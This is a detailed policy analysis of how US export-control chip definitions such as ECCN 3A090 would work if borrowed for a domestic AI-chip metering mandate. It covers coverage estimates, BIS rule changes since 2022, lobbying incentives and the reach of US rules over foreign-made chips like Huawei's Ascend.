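A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. It occupies 70 gigabytes, which fits in either an H20 or an H200. Memory bandwidth sets a limit on how quickly each chip can serve one user:

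H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds per token, or about 57 tokens per second

H200: 70 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.0146 seconds per token, or about 69 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes much less time. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token takes about 140 billion operations, which the H20 can do in about 0.0005 seconds. It spends nearly all of its time waiting for data from memory. So the H20, with 15% of the H200's TPP, can generate text for a single user at 83% of the H200's speed.

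Data centers reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. In this simple model, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 206 on the H200. When both are fully loaded, the H200 produces nearly seven times as much text. Real systems also have to read a record of each user's conversation from memory, which makes bandwidth more important. Processing a long prompt, however, depends mainly on arithmetic. The H20 is therefore a good deal more useful for running models than its TPP suggests, although it is still slow at training them.

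Market-wide estimates support the same conclusion. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Memory may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large enough that a drafter who cares about running models shouldn't rely on a threshold in operations per second alone.

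### Gaming cards above the line

A fixed speed threshold gradually covers more consumer products. Nvidia's fastest GeForce gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, has a TPP of about 2,272. The RTX 4090 of 2022 has 5,285 and the RTX 5090 of 2025 has 6,704, so the top gaming card passed the 4,800 threshold in a single generation. The next card down in 2025, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600, and its successor would need to be only a third faster to reach the threshold.

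The bandwidth tests have the same problem. The RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, above the AI OVERWATCH Act's threshold of 1,400. Only the Act's data-center exclusion keeps the card from being covered.

Once consumer cards exceed the performance threshold, a law's coverage depends on exclusions like this one. Nvidia uses the same die design in the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a card it sells for data centers. The L40S has a TPP of about 5,900, and the two cards differ by only about 11%. A mandate limited to data-center products would cover the L40S but not the RTX 4090. 3A090 as written covers both, and a home computer with an RTX 4090 would probably fall under the companion entry 4A090.

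A marketing-based exclusion is defensible because it exempts a very large number of home users at once, and an official can usually apply it by reading the product page. Gaming cards are also poorly suited to large training clusters because the RTX 4090 and 5090 lack the fast direct links that data-center processors use to combine their results. But some AI developers use gaming cards, and a buyer can still fill racks with them.

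A domestic mandate could avoid most of this trouble by basing coverage on where a chip is used. It could exempt gaming cards at the point of sale and count their TPP once an operator installs them in a data center. An operator with 10,000 RTX 5090s would then have to include their 67 million TPP in any report on the size of its cluster. Retailers and gamers would have no new duties. The cards would still lack a hardware meter, so the regulator would have to rely on the operator's records.

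### How much AI computing each definition reaches

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which are a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. The companies Epoch tracks had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, at least half of them that year. The figures leave out consumer cards but count all other chips delivered to customers, including any that were never switched on or have since been retired.

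The H20 is the main data-center chip outside 3A090. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million in 2024. H20 sales of $4.6 billion in spring 2025 add roughly 400,000, at Epoch's average price of about $11,400. Each H20 has 15% of an H100's speed, so 1.4 million H20s equal about 210,000 H100s, or 1% of the total. The other tracked chips in large-scale use appear to meet at least one of 3A090's tests.

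The January band needs a separate estimate because it leaves out Blackwell. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages outside China through October 2025. Each is worth about 2.5 H100s in the most common configuration, for a total of about 7.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's model estimates 2.54 million packages, or about 6.4 million H100 equivalents. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments for the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100 equivalents, so November and December probably added about 2 million, nearly all of it Blackwell. Including some TPU v7s and newer AMD chips, roughly 9 or 10 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents were above the band's ceilings.

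| Definition | Approximate share of tracked computing at the end of 2025 | Largest omission |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090 as written | 99% | H20 |
| 3A090, data-center products only | 99% | H20 |
| AI OVERWATCH parameters | Nearly 100% | Small or old accelerators |
| January 2026 band | About half | Blackwell |

Epoch's 90% intervals usually extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and individual estimates can be further off. Epoch first estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. Such errors barely affect the first three rows, because nearly all the chips are on the same side of the line. Even if Nvidia had sold twice as many H20s as estimated, 3A090 would still cover about 98%. The last row is less certain because it depends on how Nvidia's sales divide between two generations.

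Companies that Epoch doesn't track, such as Intel and Meta, probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing. If 3A090 covered none of their chips, which is unlikely, the share it covers would fall to about 89%. Gaming cards are harder to count. Every million RTX 4090s would add about 330,000 H100 equivalents, so about 6 million of them would equal a tenth of the tracked total. The table doesn't show that 3A090 as written covers those cards and that the data-center version does not.

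These shares go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach 66 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that quarterly sales have grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025 add up to sales of about 4.5 million H100 equivalents. If sales grew from there at You's rate, they would total about 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to 53 million.

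Most of the new chips are too fast for the January band. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, in the third quarter of 2026. That is an average of 2.5 H100s per chip, or a TPP of about 39,600, nearly twice the band's ceiling. The band's share has therefore probably dropped from about half to between a sixth and a quarter in one year. The share of 3A090 has probably risen slightly, because the total stock has grown and H20s now make up less of it.

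The same growth helps a mandate that applies only to new chips. If the stock keeps growing 3.3 times a year, chips sold before the mandate took effect would make up about 30% of all AI computing after one year and 9% after two, so a regulator wouldn't have to wait a decade for most computing to carry the required feature. Older chips would still matter to anyone looking for a hidden stockpile.

A high percentage is also a poor guide to who would have to comply. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. In Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025, Google's and Amazon's in-house designs made up about 27% of the computing shipped. All three of the broader definitions cover these chips based on their specifications, but a duty triggered only by a sale would miss most of them.

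### Which omissions matter

For an anti-smuggling mandate, 3A090's omission of the H20 is serious whenever the government restricts that chip. BIS restricted it by letter in 2025 without changing 3A090, so for a time smugglers could profit from a chip that a mandate citing the entry would have missed. The AI OVERWATCH parameters cover the H20 whether or not BIS issues a letter. Gaming cards also matter, because 3A090 covers the RTX 4090 and 5090 and a restricted buyer may want them. Limiting the definition to data-center products would exempt these cards from location checks.

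A mandate to meter large training runs in the United States could leave out the H20 with little loss of coverage, because Nvidia made the chip for China and American developers can buy faster ones. The data-center version of 3A090 works better for this purpose than the entry as written, because it keeps meters out of home computers. This holds only if a separate cluster rule counts any gaming cards that an operator gathers in one place.

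The H20's 1% share is too large to ignore when verifying an international limit. The estimated 1.4 million H20s are more than six times the 217,000 chips of that speed in the earlier training-run example. They belong to many companies, but a verifier would still have to know where they are, and public data on their location are weak. Epoch AI estimates China's stock from Nvidia's reported sales there and doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips.

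If the aim is to be able to halt computing later, chips that run finished models matter too, and the H20's 1% share of arithmetic understates its importance. Measured by memory bandwidth, 1.4 million H20s equal about 1.7 million H100s. A government would need to find these H20s to stop a dangerous model from running, and a bandwidth test is the simplest way to include them in the definition.

The January band is unsuitable as a general definition of covered chips for any of these purposes. It would make sense only for a narrow requirement on the sales BIS designed it for, such as a location check on H200s going to China.

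## Replaying the rule changes since 2022

A definition that classifies today's chips sensibly can still cause problems if BIS later rewrites it. BIS has amended its AI-chip controls many times since October 2022, so a drafter can suppose that a domestic mandate had been tied to 3A090 since then and check whether each amendment would have changed a manufacturer's duties.

### How BIS changes a rule quickly

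Most federal agencies have to follow a notice-and-comment procedure before they change a regulation. The agency publishes a proposal, gives the public time to comment, answers the significant comments and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. This often takes more than a year. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from this procedure. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS said it could skip the proposal, public participation and the delay before the rule took effect. Because the law required no proposal, BIS also didn't have to analyze the effect on small businesses.

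BIS often invites comments anyway, but after the rule is in force. An interim final rule binds companies like any other rule, and "interim" means only that the agency may revise it later. BIS received 43 relevant comments on its October 2022 rule and answered those about advanced chips a year later, in the rule that rewrote 3A090. In December 2024 it was still reviewing comments on the rewrite. A company that thinks an interim final rule is mistaken may have to obey it for more than a year before it learns whether BIS agrees.

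| Rule | Published | Companies had to comply | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3A090 | October 13, 2022 | October 21, 2022 | 8 |
| Rewrite of 3A090 | October 25, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | 23 |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 5, 2024 | December 31, 2024 | 26 |
| Worldwide licensing ("diffusion" rule) | January 15, 2025 | May 15, 2025, for most changes | 120 |
| License review for H200-class chips | January 15, 2026 | Same day | 0 |
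| Extension for chip designers | April 9, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | −2 |
| Remote access | November 19, 2026 | Same day, for most changes | 0 |

Companies usually get slightly more notice than the table shows, because BIS releases the text before it appears in the Federal Register. Counting from that release, they had 14 days' notice of the original entry and 31 days' notice of the rewrite.

Commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for longer delays, and one complained that its staff hadn't seemed ready to explain the 2022 rule when it came out. BIS agreed that more time would reduce confusion, but replied that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China stockpile the equipment and components it was trying to deny them. The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to put an export rule into effect quickly. It is also some reason to move quickly on a domestic rule, since an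 American company might buy unmetered chips before a deadline, but a domestic regulator could still find those chips afterward and require their owner to report them.

The two amendments that added chips to 3A090 gave companies 23 and 26 days to comply. Ansari cites an estimate that proper on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop. A firmware requirement could be met sooner, but not in three weeks if the designer still had to write and test the firmware.

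Huizenga's June 2026 amendment applies section 1762 to its own chip-security rules, which would let the Commerce Department write them at the same speed. But the amendment requires the department to publish proposed regulations within 270 days of enactment, ask for public feedback and issue a final rule within a year. A court would probably give that specific requirement priority over the general exemption. If the department took the full 270 days to publish its proposal, it would have about 95 days left to collect comments and revise the rule.

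The duty to publish a proposal applies to the security requirement, not to the list of covered products. The Secretary could change the definition of a covered product without notice, but the instruction to do so mostly narrows the definition, so an unannounced change would usually reduce a manufacturer's obligations. New products would be added when BIS amends 3A090, if the reference to 3A090 includes later amendments, and BIS can make those without notice too.

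### October 2022: the interconnect test

Suppose that in October 2022 Congress had required a workload meter in every "integrated circuit classified under 3A090" before its first sale or use in the United States, and that the law's coverage had changed whenever BIS amended 3A090. This exercise assumes that BIS would have made the same amendments if the law had existed.

The original entry covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed had to be at least 4,800, on much the same scale as today's TPP, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding transfers to and from its working memory. BIS wanted to control chips that could work together in large clusters, so the second condition suited a metering mandate rather well.

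Nvidia responded by slowing its chips' dedicated links. The A100 exchanged 600 gigabytes per second over these links and 64 over the standard connection to the rest of the computer, for a total of 664. The A800 had the same processor, but its dedicated links ran at 400, for a total of 464. Nvidia also slowed the H100's links and called the resulting chip the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth to other chips (GB/s) | In 3A090 from October 2022 | In 3A090 from November 2023 |
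|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,832 | 528 | No | Yes |
| L4 (small data-center card) | About 1,940 | 64 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 64 | No | Yes |

Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after BIS released the rule. It could move that quickly because the government had already restricted the A100 and H100 by letter in August 2022, and because it only had to limit an existing design. A designer can remove a capability from a chip in weeks but needs years to add a circuit. If a mandate gives short notice, the quick way to comply is to sell a chip that falls just outside the definition.

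The H800 would have left a serious gap in the hypothetical metering mandate. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The model's published size and training data imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3% of the 10^26 used in the earlier example. Nvidia made the H800 for China, but the mandate would have given it a reason to offer the chip to American buyers who didn't want a meter. Those buyers would have had the H100's arithmetic speed but lost some time to slower communication between chips.

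### October 2023: the rewrite

BIS closed that gap by dropping the interconnect test (National Law Review, 2023). The A800 and H800 then fell under the entry on processing speed alone. This was a clear improvement for the metering mandate.

The rewrite also covered chips that no sponsor of a metering mandate would have had in mind. The L4 draws about 72 watts and falls below the 4,800 TPP threshold. It was covered because its die measures only about 294 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of 6.6. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, was covered because its TPP is above 4,800 and BIS had dropped the test for communication speed. Nvidia had already been selling the card for a year and couldn't have built a meter into it with 31 days' notice. Under a mandate that used the new definition, it would have had to stop American sales just before Christmas, get a waiver or break the law.

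An export rule avoids most of this because exporters can apply for permission or use an exception, such as the one BIS created for the weaker chips and the consumer cards. A domestic mandate that borrowed the entry would have needed to have its own exceptions ready in time.

That autumn, the license requirement took effect for some chips before the new classification did. Nvidia disclosed that on October 23 the government had made the requirement effective immediately for several of Nvidia's data-center products, including the A800 and H800. The new text of 3A090 took effect on November 17. For the 25 days in between, an A800 needed a license to go to China although it wasn't a 3A090 chip, so the imaginary mandate still would not have covered it.

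Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Because BIS no longer measured the bandwidth of links between chips, Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second and reduced its computing performance instead. Each version of the entry has thus had a chip that fell just outside it, with a different weakness each time. A mandate that follows the entry would not cover these chips, which were designed to avoid an export rule.

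A more careful drafter might have written "3A090.a" in 2022, since that was the only paragraph that had any content. After the rewrite, that reference would have left out paragraph .b, which covers chips such as Nvidia's A30, with a TPP of 2,640 and a performance density of about 3.2. Naming the paragraph would have excluded unexpected additions, including the next one, but it would also have excluded a tier of chips that BIS considered useful for training large models.

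### December 2024: memory joins the entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added paragraph .c in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The paragraph covers high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Large AI models and supercomputers depend on this memory, and BIS wanted to keep it from Chinese chip designers who could make their own processors. A stack of the kind used in the H200 moves about 800 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimeters, so its density is about 7.3. Even an older stack that moves 256 gigabytes per second over 92 square millimeters exceeds the limit, with a density of 2.8.

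The heading of 3A090 describes everything under it as integrated circuits. Because the imaginary mandate applies to any "integrated circuit classified under 3A090", it would have covered memory stacks as soon as the amendment took effect, without anyone in Congress having voted for that or known it was coming.

The entry's exclusion for memory packaged with a processor wouldn't have prevented this, because the memory maker sells the stacks before they are packaged. Each of the six stacks in an H200, for example, is a 3A090.c product when the memory maker ships it to a packaging plant. Once the plant has mounted the stacks beside the processor, the whole package is a processing chip, so paragraph .c no longer applies and the package falls under .a because of its speed. The exclusion only prevents a product from being classified as both memory and a processing chip.

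High-bandwidth memory normally has a thin logic layer at the bottom that controls the stack and passes data in and out. BIS specified that memory attached to such an interface is still covered, so this layer doesn't exempt the memory maker's product.

That logic layer is the only part of a memory stack that could hold a meter, and it is poorly suited to it. It handles reads and writes but has no access to the calculation, so it could count bytes but could not easily distinguish a training run from a weather forecast. It also has no network connection for a location check. Newer stacks have more capable logic layers, and a designer could probably put an identity key in one, but the processor next to it would already have a meter. Applied literally, the mandate would require seven meters in each H200, and the six in the memory stacks would add almost nothing.

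The duty would have affected few American sales at first, because most of the packaging takes place in Asia and the stacks don't enter the United States until they are part of a finished processor. This protection is temporary, because SK Hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana and Micron also plans to package it in the United States. A regulator would probably have waived the duty for memory or declined to enforce it, but a company planning a factory would want more certainty than that.

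The rule's dates would have made matters worse for domestic sellers. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, three days before its publication in the Federal Register, and gave "exporters, reexporters, and transferors" until December 31 to comply. A domestic seller is none of these, so if the mandate relied on how the EAR classified a product, the seller's duty could have begun on December 2, without the four weeks of grace. A domestic mandate that borrows an entry should therefore set its own compliance dates.

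Careful drafters probably see the problem with paragraph .c, which covers memory. BIS's November 2026 control on data centers covers 3A090 "except 3A090.c", according to Morrison Foerster. The Senate's Chip Security Act, however, cites the whole entry, although it was introduced five months after BIS added paragraph .c.

The December rule also made a change that could affect a mandate without changing which chips it covers. BIS clarified that a software key that unlocks hardware, or renews the right to use it, is classified under the software entry corresponding to that hardware. An American company that sent an offline-licensing permit to an H200 in France would probably be exporting a controlled item, and would have to check the rules for each renewal. Sending a permit from California to Texas would not raise this issue.

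### 2025: licensing changes and the chips stay put

BIS published two large rules in the last week of the Biden administration. The diffusion rule created a worldwide licensing system for paragraph .a chips that treated groups of countries differently. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026, for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule did not change the speed and density tests, so the imaginary mandate would have covered the same processors as before.

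The other rule set up the foundry presumption, so it would have mattered only to a mandate that had borrowed that note.

In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20 without publishing a rule. The EAR let the agency require a license for a particular product by writing to the company. On April 9 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Other companies and the public learned of this from Nvidia's securities filing. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July it announced that officials had promised to grant licenses. They began granting them in August, under a reported arrangement that gave the government 15% of the revenue.

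During those four months, Nvidia lost and then regained the ability to sell the H20 in China, but the chip was never covered by 3A090. The bandwidth test in the letter suited the H20 better than anything in the published entry, but BIS didn't add it to 3A090, so neither the test nor the politics would have changed which chips a mandate following the entry covered.

On May 13, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule and would rescind it. The text stayed in the printed regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies couldn't be sure during that time which parts were still valid, because some restated older guidance that had never been withdrawn. One example was the license requirement for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that sales of advanced chips to these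 subsidiaries needed licenses. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses because of the earlier uncertainty. Administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

BIS removed most of the diffusion rule in November 2026. It kept a license exception for chips used in certain development and manufacturing work abroad. It also kept the worldwide reach of the rule that applies American controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS deleted control-list entry 4E091, which the diffusion rule had added to cover the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). A statute that had cited 4E091 in early 2025 would now cite an entry that no longer exists, so an ECCN isn't guaranteed to last two years.

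The government also reversed itself on which companies could receive chips. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed companies to many of their affiliates, and in November it suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to January 10, 2027. None of these changes affected any chip's classification.

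### 2026: more of the same

The January 2026 rule made it easier for exporters to get permission to send the H200 to China, and BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result. The chip remained in 3A090.a, so an American H200 would have needed its meter throughout.

In April BIS did amend 3A090, but only by moving a deadline in the note about the foundry presumption.

November's remote-access rule changed a good deal of export law but left the speed and density thresholds unchanged. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new license requirement for data centers narrowed that position considerably. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release,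 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Following an executive order, the November rule also replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout. A statute that had borrowed the regulations' phrase "AI commodities" would then have needed some interpretation. The rule did not change the code 3A090, which modestly supports citing codes rather than descriptions.

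### What the count shows

| Change after the original entry | What moved | Would the mandate's coverage have changed? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rewrite | Tests in 3A090 | Yes: added H800, L4, RTX 4090 and others |
| December 2024 memory rule | New paragraph in 3A090 | Yes: added memory stacks |
| January 2025 diffusion rule | License requirement | No |
| January 2025 foundry rule | Presumption in a note | Only if the mandate borrowed the note |
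| February 2025 correction | License table | No |
| April 2025 H20 letter | License requirement for one company's chips | No |
| May 2025 announcement | Enforcement | No |
| Summer 2025 H20 reversal | License decisions | No |
| Affiliates rule and its suspension | Restricted customers | No |
| January 2026 H200 rule | License review policy | No |
| April 2026 extension | Date in the foundry note | Only if the mandate borrowed the note |
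| November 2026 remote-access rule | License requirements and the foundry note | Only if the mandate borrowed the note |

Of these 12 changes, two would have altered which chips the mandate covered, and three more would have mattered only to a mandate that had borrowed the foundry presumption. The other seven would not have affected coverage. The total depends on how one counts, since the H20 restriction and its reversal could be treated as one change, but no reasonable count would reverse the result.

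The record since 2022 gives little support to the worry that borrowing export-control chip definitions would tie a safety rule to export politics. Critics fear that a trade deal with Beijing could then decide whether a data center in Texas needs a meter. The most political episodes were the fight over the diffusion rule, the H20 restriction and its reversal, the truce over affiliates and the opening for the H200. In each, the government acted through license requirements, license decisions or lists of customers, rather than by changing the chip definitions. Nearly all of these episodes would have affected a mandate that depended on license status.

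This pattern also seems likely to continue, because a president who wants to sell H200s to China usually still wants to deny them to Iran. License policy can make that distinction, add conditions, and change again in a few months. Moving the H200 out of 3A090 would loosen the control for every destination, and the government would lose the leverage it gets from deciding each application.

The size and timing of the changes that did get through are less reassuring than their number. The 2023 rewrite would have extended a hardware duty to a popular gaming card with a month's warning, and the memory rule would have imposed a duty that the product couldn't sensibly meet. One such change in four years could harm a manufacturer more than a dozen changes in license policy. Both changes were political in the wider sense, since BIS made them to hold back China's military, but they were attempts to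 close gaps in the controls and did not follow a bargain or a change of president.

Four years is also a short record. Every change to the tests so far has widened the entry overall, but BIS could still narrow it. Between 1999 and 2002, the government raised the speed limit for computer exports to countries including China several times because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Gaming cards have already passed the 4,800 threshold, so similar pressure on 3A090 is likely. If BIS controlled only chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the mandate would no longer cover the H200 and about half of the AI computing capacity that existed at the end of 2025. That might be a sensible export decision, but it would be a bad reason to stop metering those chips.

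A drafter would have to read each amendment to part 774 to know whether it changed coverage. Seven of the 12 changes amended that part, but only two of those seven altered the tests or added a paragraph to 3A090.

### Whether a mandate would draw lobbyists to the definition

The replay's weakest assumption is that BIS and the chip companies would have behaved the same way if the mandate had existed. Until now, a company that wanted to sell a chip in China could get most of what it wanted from a license, so it had limited reason to fight over the chip's classification. If classification also determined whether the chip needed a meter in the United States, a license would no longer be enough, and the company would have more reason to contest the classification.

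The domestic market is much larger than the Chinese one. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, customers with American billing addresses provided about 47% of Nvidia's revenue, and customers in China, including Hong Kong, about 13%. The comparison overstates what a company could lose from a domestic mandate, because an export ban can end a sale, while a meter only makes the chip somewhat more expensive or less attractive. A company might spend a great deal to keep a remote off switch out of its best-selling product, but it probably wouldn't spend much to avoid a free firmware check.

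Chip companies can already influence the tests through the technical advisory committees that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consults. These committees include industry experts and hold some of their sessions in private. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had consulted them extensively to revise the parameters of 3A090. Consulting them is reasonable, since the companies know more about chips than the agency does. But because BIS has no duty to publish a proposal, it could settle on a higher threshold before anyone who cared about the domestic mandate had heard of the idea.

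Industry pressure has mattered before. Nvidia opposed the diffusion rule (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025), as did other companies and several allied governments. BIS abandoned the rule before exporters had to comply with most of it. A new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's policy, so lobbying may not have decided the outcome.

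Pressure could also come from the other side. Groups that wanted more computing metered would have reason to ask BIS for lower thresholds, and American exporters would lose sales if BIS agreed. BIS might also hesitate to add a chip to 3A090, even one useful to a foreign military, because doing so would disrupt American retailers. In that case the mandate would weaken the export controls whose definitions it borrowed.

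The closest real test is Treasury's outbound investment rule, which has relied on the performance parameters in 3A090.a since January 2025. BIS hasn't changed those parameters since then, and there is no public sign that investors have asked it to. But the rule restricts investment in Chinese chip designers and doesn't cost Nvidia anything on its American sales, so the companies with the most influence over 3A090 have had little reason to object.

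## Extending the mandate to other countries

A large training run can take place in any country with enough chips and electricity, so a purely American mandate could miss some of the runs that worry its supporters. The simplest extension would be to apply the same duty to 3A090 chips everywhere, but an American agency wrote that entry and can rewrite it, and Congress doesn't govern data centers in Frankfurt or Shenzhen. Either the United States has to apply its own rules to chips abroad, or other governments have to adopt a definition they can accept.

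### How far US rules reach foreign-made chips

A chip that a foreign company designs and makes abroad can still be subject to the EAR, mainly through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The April 2026 version of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies this rule to a foreign-made chip under 3A090 or a related entry if the chip is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as controlled design software. The rule also applies to such a chip if a "major component" of the foreign factory that made it is itself a direct product of such technology.

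The second test is broad because BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as any equipment essential to making the item, including testing equipment. One essential machine built with the listed technology can therefore bring a factory's 3A090 chips under American rules. In late 2024 the rule applied only to chips going to certain countries or to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The diffusion rule extended it to every destination, and BIS kept that extension in November 2026.

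A worldwide mandate could not rely on this jurisdiction alone. The rule only covers chips that 3A090 and its companion entries already describe, so a mandate with a lower threshold would have no such legal basis for the chips it added. For example, if a Chinese company made a processor with the H20's speed and die area, the rule wouldn't apply. BIS has a separate rule for products involving certain companies on its Entity List of restricted parties, but that rule depends on who takes part in the transaction more than on what the chip can do.

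BIS also has limited means of checking compliance abroad. Its regulations direct officials working in another country to act consistently with local law where possible, and state that following US rules doesn't excuse companies from following foreign ones. An American inspector would need China's permission to examine a meter in Shenzhen.

### Huawei's chips as a test case

Huawei's Ascend 910C is fast enough for 3A090.a, so a mandate that borrowed the entry would nominally cover it. BIS claimed authority over the chip in May 2025, when its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) said that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere in the world might break US law. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, selling, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

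BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed their 3A090-level chips with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology. Sending the design files to a foundry and sending the finished chips back would then both have required licenses. If nobody obtained those licenses, the chips were the product of a violation, and using them could also be a violation. BIS wrote that there was a "high probability" that someone had needed a license, without tracing the history of any particular chip, and it told buyers to confirm with their suppliers that the licenses existed.

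Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* notes that the guidance applies to non-Americans with no other connection to the United States, and that overcoming the presumption would be hard in practice. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) compares the guidance with earlier BIS notices about aircraft bound for Russia and Belarus. The legal logic is similar, but the facts are harder to establish for a chip. An aircraft has a known manufacturer and a registration history, while outsiders have to infer which software and machines were used to produce an Ascend chip.

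China's government rejected the claim and called the guidance "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). The law firm Freshfields reports that China also invoked its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A cloud company with business in both the United States and China could therefore be penalized in the United States for using an Ascend chip and sued in China for refusing to use one.

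The dispute suggests that American pressure would work better on some buyers of Ascend chips than on Huawei. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so the threat of losing American supplies gives it little reason to add a meter. A Malaysian data center that wants Nvidia chips as well as Ascends has much more to lose. But even if it fitted every Ascend with an approved meter, it could still be breaking US law by using them. A safety mandate allows people to use a powerful chip if it carries the required feature, while BIS's guidance is meant to stop them from using Ascends at all. The United States would have to authorize the use of metered Ascends before it could expect anyone to meter them.

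The legal claim may also weaken over time. If a Chinese company used only Chinese design software and factory equipment with no link to American technology, the foreign direct product rule would no longer apply to its chips. Ansari warns more generally that hardware governance depends on a few companies making most advanced chips, and that the period in which this holds is getting shorter.

### What other countries' lists cover

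If US law can't extend the duty, other governments could apply it under their own laws. That would be easier if their control lists already described the same chips, but the best-known recent additions to those lists give little evidence that they do.

| List | Notable recent additions | Relation to 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Advanced computing chips, with programmable logic as an example (November 2025) | Overlapping subject, but matching thresholds are not established |
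| United Kingdom | Quantum computers, cryogenic chips and some chipmaking technology (April 2024) | These additions don't define AI processors |
| Japan | 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment (July 2023) | These additions control the means of making chips |
| Taiwan | Huawei and SMIC as restricted customers (June 2025) | This step names companies; Taiwan bases its product list on the EU's |

The EU has come closest. Its 2025 update expressly covers certain advanced computing devices, such as field programmable logic devices, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after purchase, according to Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025). 3A090 also lists programmable logic among its examples, but the two entries would need the same formula, thresholds and exclusions before a company could classify a chip once and use the answer in both places. All four governments amend their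 lists regularly, so a drafter would need to compare the current entries parameter by parameter before relying on a match.

The EU also moves more slowly. The European Commission updates the list through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* dates the Commission's regulation to September 8, 2025, and its publication to November 14, 67 days later. The update included decisions that international export-control groups had made in 2024. By comparison, BIS gave companies 23 days after publication to comply with its 2023 rewrite of 3A090. If the EU had been copying that entry, the H800 could have been covered in the United States for months before it was covered in the EU.

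The Wassenaar Arrangement was meant to prevent such differences. Its 42 member states agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, and each applies the list through national law. But decisions require consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block a new entry. China and Taiwan are not members, although China is the main target of the American controls and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors.

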